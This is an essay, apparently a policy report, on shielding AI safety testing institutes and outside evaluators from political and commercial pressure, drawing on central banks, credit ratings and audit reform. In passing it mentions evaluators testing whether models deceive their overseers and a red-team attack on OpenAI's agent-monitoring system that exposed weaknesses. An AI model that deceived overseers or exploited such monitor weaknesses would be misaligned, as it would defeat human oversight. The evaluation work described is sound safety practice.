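So far, populists have mostly directed their anger about AI at companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conference of nationalist conservatives in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders' staff published a report the next month titled *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. Neither was attacking people who test models. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also introduced a bill in September to create a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. Tech Brew (2025) noted a widening split between populist Republicans and the party's Silicon Valley allies.

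Voters seem to feel much the same. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a poll by another advocacy group, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing.

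People who distrust science also tend to be wary of AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much they accepted science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Those who accepted it least were slightly more likely than those who accepted it most to think AI highly risky for society (53% against 48%), and much less likely to support AI research (half against three-quarters). A body that checks AI companies' claims might appeal to people who would reject a panel of climate scientists, but the survey didn't ask about such a body. The researchers also note that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

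Some officials have targeted safety work itself. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A politician could easily extend that charge to an institute that relies on AI companies for access and hires their former staff. Populists who hate those companies could then see the institute as part of the same elite.

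Party loyalty could also weaken the current agreement. In a Harris Poll covered by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was one point. If voters come to associate particular companies with one party, a critical report on a model may look partisan however the testers write it.

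### What an institute can do

Plain public reports have the best experimental support, because the Bank of England and Federal Reserve studies tested something close to them. A report might open with two sentences that a newspaper could print unchanged, saying what the model did and how much worse that was than what the last model did. In June 2026, 89% of adults wanted companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The US center, which stopped publishing that year, can issue such reports only if its superiors allow it.

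Showing how a test works may persuade people more than the testers' credentials do. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 71% of adults said that for them to consider information factual, it was extremely or very important that it come with an explanation of how it was gathered, while 21% said the same about personally agreeing with it. People may overstate their standards in such answers, but there is some experimental support. Rosman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 Germans and ran an experiment with 588, and found that people trusted research more when scientists shared their data and materials, although the experiment's results were less consistent. An AI safety institute has to keep its current tests from developers, but it could release old tasks once it has replaced them and let a few outside scientists rerun the current ones in confidence.

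Rosman and colleagues also tested whether open practices offset the loss of trust that comes with private funding, and they found no evidence that they did. An institute would do better to refuse company money, publish every access agreement, and disclose which of its testers used to work for a developer. No experiment has shown how much these steps would raise trust in an AI safety institute, but because so few people trust AI executives, an institute could lose a lot of trust by seeming close to them.

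Citizen panels would address the complaint that experts alone choose what to study. A panel could rank the dangers an institute should test for. In Oregon, small groups of randomly selected voters spend several days questioning advocates and experts about a ballot measure, and the state prints their conclusions in its voters' pamphlet. Már and Gastil (2020) found that reading these statements made other voters better informed, including people whose political loyalties might have led them to resist the facts. The University of Maryland uses a cheaper method, giving survey respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking their opinion. In one survey on autonomous weapons, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty to ban them. There is little evidence yet that panels protect the body that convenes them.

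The evidence for seeking allies in several parties comes mainly from history. In his 2001 book, Carpenter compared federal departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Agriculture Department gained room to act on their own because they had supporters in different parties, while the Interior Department never built a comparable following. AI testing already has sponsors from both parties in Congress, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few Americans think either party handles AI better. This is a good time for an institute to brief the opposition as thoroughly as the government. If the opposition wins the next election, it will then be less inclined to treat the testers as its predecessor's appointees.

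### Does publicity make an institute a target?

All these strategies make an institute better known and therefore easier to attack. If a report names a model, its developer has a reason to lobby ministers, and populists can portray a director who appears on television as a representative of the elite. Merkley's results suggest that populist rhetoric could then turn some listeners against the institute's findings. A cautious director might prefer to brief officials privately and stay out of the news.

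But a quiet institute depends entirely on the officials it briefs. The Office of Technology Assessment kept a fairly low profile, and Congress still closed it. Secrecy also lowers p, the chance that anyone notices interference. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, who study populism and central banks, note that dismissing a governor damages a government because everyone can see it, so governments may prefer subtler pressure. They recommend that central banks explain their independence to the public and that legislators design legal protections so that weakening them is visible and politically damaging.

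An institute can also choose what it becomes known for. If it publishes only alarming results, or its director says what the law should be, it will look like a campaign group. If it publishes every result in the same format on a fixed schedule, many of its reports will contain good news that developers want to quote to customers. Those developers will have their own reason to object if a minister stops the reports.

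## The case for keeping the institutes answerable to elected leaders

A minister who overrules a testing institute may be protecting a friendly company or doing what voters asked for at the last election. Legal protection and a strong reputation make the institute harder to overrule in either case, which is why some people oppose insulating it from political control at all. They argue that voters can correct officials only through the politicians who direct those officials, so voters cannot correct an institute that no politician directs.

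### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An AI model might bring a new antibiotic to patients a year sooner but also slightly raise the chance of a biological attack. Scientists can try to estimate both effects, but no experiment can show whether the cures would justify the danger, and a virologist's opinion on that should count for no more than a bus driver's. If the staff of an independent institute declare the model too dangerous, they make that choice for everyone, and voters can't remove them for it.

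Central banks have faced this objection for decades. Paul Tucker's *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) opens with Milton Friedman's 1964 question of whether an independent monetary authority should be "a fourth branch of the constitutional structure". In Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers*, opponents of independent agencies define agency independence as "a lack of accountability to the American people" and accuse progressives of handing power to insulated elites. The Supreme Court's June 2026 removal rulings addressed a constitutional version of this argument.

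Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends independent central banks but thinks unelected experts in general have too much power. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that democracies survive bad governments partly because voters can remove them without losing faith in the system. Voters can't remove an independent regulator, so its failures may turn them against the system. If an independent institute missed a danger in a model and people died, its independence could strengthen the populism that it was meant to protect the institute from.

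Insulated experts may also pursue their own goal too hard. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, compared the German central bank, which barely answered to legislators, with the US Federal Reserve, which answers to Congress. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of a year's GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, compared with about 1.8% in the United States. They warned that central banks without such accountability were likely to become too conservative, although they admitted that a wider comparison of countries showed no trade-off between inflation and output.

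AI testers could become too cautious for a similar reason. The public would blame them for missing a danger but would hardly notice if a nervous developer delayed a useful product. An institute that can't block releases does less harm by being overcautious than a central bank does, but that would change if Congress or Parliament gave it that power.

### Was safety a cover for censorship and big companies?

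Some officials claim that safety bodies served other purposes from the start. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). TIME's *JD Vance Rails Against ‘Excessive’ AI Regulation at Paris Summit* transcribes part of the speech, in which he said that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask "whether that safety regulation is for the benefit of our people" or for the company's. In September 2026 he called the companies' requests a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026).

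Vance's suspicion makes economic sense. A compulsory test costing $5 million per model would add only 0.5% to a large company's $1 billion training budget, but it would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule even if the test found nothing useful.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added the charge of censorship when he renamed the US institute in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a pretext and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute's tests were voluntary, and it had no power to limit anyone. None of its tests on o1 measured the model's politics. Lutnick kept much of this work, telling the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,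 biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, found the statement "somewhat contradictory" because it upheld national security standards and also promised that they wouldn't limit innovators.

The charge of censorship has some basis. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute's earlier agreement with outside researchers had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race or gender. Someone who regards correcting such models as political could fairly object to spending public money on it, but inviting research is very different from restricting speech. The center later studied censorship in Chinese models. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask about the center's missing director and why it had stopped publishing that work (Khanna, 2026).

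The charge about incumbents is stronger. Large developers had testing agreements with the institute, and a favorable government report could help them win customers. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported. Still, voluntary tests put no burden on start-ups, and the administration's plans may do more for the leading companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, described the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House launched alongside six leading developers. Its head may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, which would give incumbents a much larger role in writing the rules than the testing institute ever did.

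Political control also hasn't stopped the government from restricting AI companies in the name of national security. In June 2026 Lutnick's Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its technology or transfer it to foreign nationals in the United States. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that this was the first time the department had used that power under a 2018 law. The requirement limited Anthropic far more directly than the testers could.

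### Money, secrets and attention

The practical argument for political control is that a testing body needs the support of senior politicians. Britain's institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and its chair reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. A body several layers down in a ministry might have spent its first year asking for basic resources.

Testers need classified information as much as money, especially when they check whether AI could help someone build a weapon. Intelligence agencies may know which steps defeated people who tried to build one, and a test of whether AI helps with those steps is more useful than a general biology exam. Under Lutnick's statement, the center was to lead only *unclassified* evaluations and coordinate with the intelligence agencies on methods. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence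 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the director of national intelligence heads the force, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary. A testing director who could call any of them would have a better chance of getting classified information, money or an urgent meeting about an alarming result.

An adviser can be close to a leader without flattering him. Field Marshal Alan Brooke, Britain's top soldier in the Second World War, argued with Winston Churchill in 1944 and said that if he ever pretended to agree, Churchill should get rid of him, "because I am no use to him anymore". Tucker, who quotes Brooke in the slides for a 2018 lecture on his book, *Unelected Power*, says a general can keep pressing unwelcome advice because the leader can always dismiss him. In Tucker's view, a central banker shouldn't keep pressing because he has job security, although he may repeat his advice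 in public if he shows how it bears on his mandate.

But Brooke advised in private, and Churchill needed to hear the truth to win the war. A hospital choosing an AI model sees only the published report, which it will trust less if it thinks the president's staff edited it. An adviser's closeness to power is therefore more useful for warning a government than for informing everyone else. The US center's recent move toward the White House will test whether this closeness brings the promised benefits.

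### Choosing the goal and choosing the method

Debelle and Fischer offered a way to keep elected leaders in charge without letting them control everything. They separated *goal independence*, a central bank's freedom to decide what to achieve, from *instrument independence*, its freedom to decide how to achieve it. They thought a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence. New Zealand's central bank had this arrangement. It agreed an inflation target with the government and then chose its own methods.

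A comparison of 17 industrialized countries found that inflation tended to be lower where the law gave the central bank a goal of monetary stability and where the bank could set interest rates and refuse to finance the government. Rules about appointments showed no significant link to inflation. The sample is small, and countries that disliked inflation may simply have passed stricter laws. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), Debelle reported that the link between a bank's control over its policy tools and low inflation had held through another 20 years of data. He also rejected the complaint about unelected bureaucrats, because civil servants in many fields carry out goals that politicians set.

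For AI, this means ministers choose which dangers the institute examines and how much risk is acceptable, while the testers choose the methods, interpret the results and publish them. In the antibiotic example, the testers would report how much the model helps an attacker, and the minister would decide whether the cure is worth that risk. Voters could then punish the minister for a bad choice, and the minister couldn't use a false report to defend it.

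This division has a loophole, because a minister can avoid an unwelcome finding about a favored company's model by never asking the institute to examine it. Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks for the center included assessing foreign adversaries' models and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. A later secretary could make those its only jobs without altering any findings. Tucker proposes that legislators set a specific goal after public debate, so that ministers can't change it through appointments. A law might require the institute to test every model above a certain level of capability for specified dangers, and let ministers add to the list but not shorten it.

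### A biological-weapons test

Suppose a minister asks whether a model helps people without scientific training do the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous pathogen. She decides that the model may at most double the success rate they could achieve with the internet alone. The testers can't let anyone make a pathogen, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. They give 200 people internet access, and give 100 of them the model as well. Of those 100, 18 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without the model.

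The model has multiplied the success rate by 1.8, which is within the minister's limit. But the groups are small enough for luck to matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.7, so the model might not help at all, or it might nearly quadruple the success rate.

When testers cannot be confident whether a model exceeds the limit, the result depends on the burden of proof. The model passes if they must be confident that it exceeds the limit before failing it, but fails if they must be confident that it stays within the limit before passing it. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one. That is a question of values, so the minister should decide it, but she may not realize that she has to. If she doesn't, the testers will decide for her, perhaps by following the usual practice in their field.

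Testers also make value judgments when they decide who counts as untrained, how much time people get, and how closely the harmless tasks should resemble the real ones. Debelle and Fischer noticed a milder version of this problem in central banking, where even a bank with a fixed target for the money supply would have to make technical decisions about how to hit it. The best an AI institute can do is list the choices that could change the verdict and ask the minister to settle them before testing starts.

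A minister who has seen a test result could change the risk limit to suit it. When British inflation stayed above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012, Debelle thought it important that the government didn't raise the target to match. An AI institute could publish the minister's limit and standard of proof before the test. She could still accept a higher risk later, but everyone would see the change.

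Decisions about publication are the hardest to divide between ministers and the institute, because ministers may know more than the testers about who could misuse a full report. Under Tucker's principles, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, the law should explicitly state any power to overrule an independent agency, and politicians who use it should have to tell the legislature and the public. The minister could then withhold the dangerous details by giving written notice to a committee, while the institute still published the figure of 1.8 and the range around it.

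### Does AI testing meet Tucker's conditions?

Tucker thinks a task should go to an agency that politicians can't direct from day to day only if the task meets seven conditions. He wrote them with central banks and regulators in mind. The table applies them to the two jobs in an AI test.

| Tucker's condition | Setting the acceptable risk | Deciding what the tests show |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Not yet | Yes, as accurate and timely reports |
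| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | No agreed level of risk | Probably; most voters in both US parties support testing |
| Politicians struggle to keep their promises | Sometimes | Yes |
| The methods work, and outside experts can judge them | No method can settle it | Partly; the science is young |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or power | No | Mostly |
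| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes | Only if they see the results |
| Society can reward good work with esteem | Perhaps | Yes, at least among scientists |

Setting the acceptable risk clearly doesn't qualify for independence, so elected leaders should keep that job. Deciding what the tests show comes much closer to qualifying, but oversight is a serious weakness. Tucker criticizes bank supervision for the same reason. Supervisors say they can't publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values. An AI institute that kept its results secret to protect companies would have the same problem, so publishing more would strengthen its claim to independence.

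Tucker's conditions may also be stricter than an AI institute needs. He argues that expertise alone doesn't justify independence, because experts could simply publish their advice and let politicians decide. An AI institute already does roughly that, so protecting its findings gives it far less power than a central bank has. But if a law banned any model that failed the institute's tests, the testers' technical choices would decide which products companies could sell, and critics of unelected power would have a much better case for keeping politicians involved.

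## The case for spreading testing among outside evaluators

Legal protection, a good reputation and political accountability all leave the findings with one government body, so anyone who gains control of that body controls what the public learns. Supporters of the fourth answer doubt that any safeguard can fully prevent this. They want many organizations to test the same models, including outside evaluators, which are non-profits or companies separate from both governments and the model's developer.

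Suppose a tester has a 30% chance of giving in when a minister asks it to hide a finding. If five testers have made the same finding and each decides separately, the chance that all five give in is about 1 in 400. But if all five need the same developer's permission or the same foundation's money, pressure on that one backer could silence them all, so the number of separate backers matters more than the number of testers.

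Several testers are also useful when nobody is interfering, because they don't yet agree on how to test. The US and UK teams ranked o1 differently on their hacking puzzles, and a country with a single tester would have seen only one of those results. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in her own name, warns that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies in ways the science can't yet support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

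For now, developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of their funding.

### Who funds METR and Apollo Research?

METR is a non-profit, funded mainly by donations, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing from developers, in the form of tokens. It isn't wholly separate from governments either, since its backers include the UK institute and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

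METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, and in August 2026 METR reported new commitments of around $71 million over six months. The $71 million is about seven times the US center's annual budget. A legislature that underfunds its own testers may therefore have little effect on outside evaluators' budgets, although donors can lose interest too.

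Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, generally asks the organizations that commission its evaluations to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. It has also received philanthropic money, including a grant of about $2.2 million recommended by Open Philanthropy.

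In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents, which it would offer first to companies leading in developing or using them. A developer could then be both Apollo's customer and the subject of its reports. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. That director can object to a lenient report, but the other two can outvote them.

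### Who controls access and publication?

METR ran its most ambitious assessment so far in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that none of them could veto. Some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

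METR disclosed the limits of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A company could drop out silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Companies could also remove private details, and METR noted this only if it thought the removal mattered to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work relies on good relationships with them.

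Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

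Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to be one, because Anthropic can revoke its access at any time and the two organizations' staff are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside.

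These ties also give politicians something to attack. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Critics also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. No minister can dismiss METR, but attacks like these could still lead its audience to stop listening.

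### When companies choose their own examiner

An examiner who wants to work for a company again has a reason to please it. The company can hire someone more lenient next year, so it doesn't need to bribe or threaten anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in comments to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, that strict AI auditors may lose business to lenient ones, and that the market then captures the whole profession.

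Adding evaluators can leave the public less protected if the developer chooses which reports to publish. Suppose five honest evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all five have to publish, the chance that they all miss it is one in 100,000. If the developer hires them privately and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance that it can publish a clean one is 41%, compared with 10% if it had hired only one evaluator.

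Credit ratings before 2008 worked much like the second case. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could shop around for a better grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that got the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded. Bad models and a national fall in house prices also contributed to the failure, but competition among agencies didn't prevent it.

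The Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence, because researchers there changed the rules for some firms and not others. Each year, certain polluting plants had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

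About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to some firms being more honest than others. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

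The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, pay or rechecking mattered most. An AI test would also be harder to recheck, because two good teams can disagree about the same model, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. The trial shows how to stop companies from corrupting their examiners, but Gujarat's regulator wanted honest reports enough to help run it, and a government that preferred false reports would have had no reason to take part.

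### An audit board and an AI clearinghouse

Congress dealt with a similar problem in company accounts after the energy firm Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A 2002 law banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees.

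Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although a committee of independent directors now has to make the choice. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because of their apparent risk, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, without inspections outsiders might not have known about any of these failures. NTIA considered the rules for financial audits relatively effective and passed on suggestions for a similar board for AI.

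The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would go further and stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Its September 2026 memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

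| Arrangement | Who approves examiners? | Who chooses one? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | A federal regulator | The issuer | The issuer |
| US company audits since 2002 | The oversight board | The company's independent directors | The company |
| Gujarat trial | The state regulator | Chance | A central pool |
| Proposed AI clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a shared fund |

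In their memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that private auditors do the testing and a federal clearinghouse oversee them, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will erode federal agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. But a president who could direct the clearinghouse could have it withdraw an unwelcome auditor's accreditation or send a favored company to a friendly auditor. The 2002 board has the same weakness. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and in 2021, a few months after a change of president, the commission removed the board's chairman.

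Choosing evaluators by lot would leave less room for favoritism. Suppose three of ten accredited evaluators would go easy on a certain company. An official who favors the company and can choose any two evaluators will choose two of those three. A random draw would pick two of them once in 15 times, and anyone could attend the draw. The clearinghouse would also need to publish its grounds for removing evaluators and let them appeal. Otherwise, an official could remove evaluators until only friendly ones remained.

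A non-governmental fund would avoid this risk because no minister would control it. Tech Policy Press published a plan in which an independent non-profit, instead of the companies, would select assessors and pay them from a shared fund. But no law would require developers to contribute. The clearinghouse's fee is also optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out.

Even a compulsory system could meet resistance. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate new securities. The final law required only a study, and regulators never introduced the assignments.

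Other advocates would leave more to the market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favors competing private verifiers licensed by the government. Developers would opt in, partly to gain more legal certainty. If passing brought legal protection, careless developers would value a lenient verifier even more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

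There is also a case for keeping the most sensitive tests in government. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle the more routine audits under public supervision. But an AI safety institute would then hold the findings that politicians have most reason to suppress, so outsiders would still need enough access to notice if any were missing.

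### What state laws add

State governments can require audits without waiting for Congress. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Laws in California and New York rely more on disclosure. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours.

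The Illinois law gives evaluators customers who can't opt out of an audit, which evaluators lack almost everywhere else in the United States. It also spreads political control, because a president can replace the head of the US center but can't dismiss an Illinois official. But if developers may choose their auditors, requiring audits doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat. An audit may also check only whether a company followed its own procedures, without testing its models.

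Congress could still preempt, or override, these laws because federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. The White House proposed this in a national framework that AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as not enacted. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft includes a three-year override. If it covered the Illinois audits and began in early 2027, it would last until early 2030 and eliminate the first two years of audits.

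Preemption would not necessarily end independent checks, since the same U.S. House draft includes provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. A strong federal audit might be better than several inconsistent state ones, and it would cover every developer in the country. But evaluators would then depend on a single government for their legal powers, and spreading the work is supposed to prevent that.

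### If one country's institute goes silent

A government can silence its own institute more easily than foreign ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Several of them, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. The institutes also belong to an international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download.

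If one member of the network stopped publishing, the others could run similar tests on any model they could download or buy access to. Shared software would make their results easier to compare with that member's earlier reports. The others could also hire some of its staff, or at least keep using its methods. The network makes interference easier to discover, because a government that suppressed a finding about a released model would risk a foreign institute publishing the same finding a month later.

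Spreading testing helps much less with models that developers haven't released. The network's members can't compel a company to hand one over, and most of the leading developers are American, so Washington can pressure them directly, as it did when British testers had to wait 17 days for new models in September and October 2026. An institute in Paris or Tokyo couldn't have helped, because it would have needed the same companies' permission. The network also can't publish what a silenced member learned from classified information or under a confidentiality agreement.

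A foreign report may also appeal mainly to citizens who already distrust their government. A populist leader could dismiss it as an attempt by foreigners to hold back the country's companies. Domestic evaluators would avoid that charge, which is a reason to have both foreign and domestic evaluators.

### Evaluators that depend on goodwill

In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that an external auditor or evaluator should check whether their safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Avani Desai says it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells such assessments and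 would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check her description against the two-page text.

Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests only on "their goodwill". Some of this voluntary testing has led to reports that are uncomfortable for the companies. OpenAI let a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October 2026 METR published several weaknesses they had found. A company may accept such criticism because it can fix the faults and gain credit for openness.

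A finding that threatened a product launch would be a harder test. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a credible evaluation but would lose 30 from an honest report of a serious flaw. Staying would leave it 20 worse off, so it will withdraw if it can do so unnoticed. If the evaluator has to announce the withdrawal, and the developer would lose 25 from the bad publicity, it does better to stay. Evaluators could therefore gain some protection without any new law by naming all participants at the start and announcing any withdrawal. But voluntary testing would still be weakest when the findings are most serious, because a developer that would lose 50 from the report would be 40 worse off if it stayed, and so would leave anyway.

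A legal right of access for evaluators would make it harder for companies to withdraw from testing. The European Union has moved towards one. Its code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for external evaluators to get free access to models that could pose systemic risks, Fortune (2026) reported. The EU AI Office's power to enforce the act's rules for such models was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Evaluators with such a right would depend less on companies and more on the government that enforces it. If Illinois, the EU and Washington each granted this right, a hostile government could take away only what it had granted, although Congress could also take away Illinois's.

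## Does legal independence survive populist governments? The evidence from central banks

Many central banks already had strong legal protection when populists came to power, so their record is evidence in the dispute over whether to protect AI testers by law or rely on their reputation. If law matters more, populists should rarely manage to weaken the statutes, and the banks with the best statutes should face less pressure and have lower inflation. If reputation matters more, a good statute should make little difference once a government is determined to interfere, and governments should hold back mainly where they would lose money or votes by interfering.

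### Do the laws themselves last?

Legislators have continued to strengthen the legal independence of central banks as populist parties have gained support. According to IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, reforms after 2016 increased it in 35 cases and reduced it in seven.

A worldwide count could still hide losses in the countries where populism grew. Scheurer and colleagues looked for such losses in annual data on about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. They measured populism by the rhetoric of political parties, scored central banks' legal independence on two indices that run from 0 to 1, and allowed for other influences such as government debt and exchange rates. When populism rose within a country, legal independence tended to be lower by about 0.046 on one index and 0.117 on the other.

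Countries whose politics were more populist on average did not have weaker laws protecting central bank independence than other countries. That may be because so many countries adopted strong laws in the 1990s, whatever their politics, which left later populists with more legal protections to remove.

A handful of governments may account for much of the result, because cuts to legal independence are rare. Carola Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) reports that about 1.5% of central banks lost some legal independence each year from 2010 to 2012. At that rate, 60 countries would make only about 20 cuts in 23 years.

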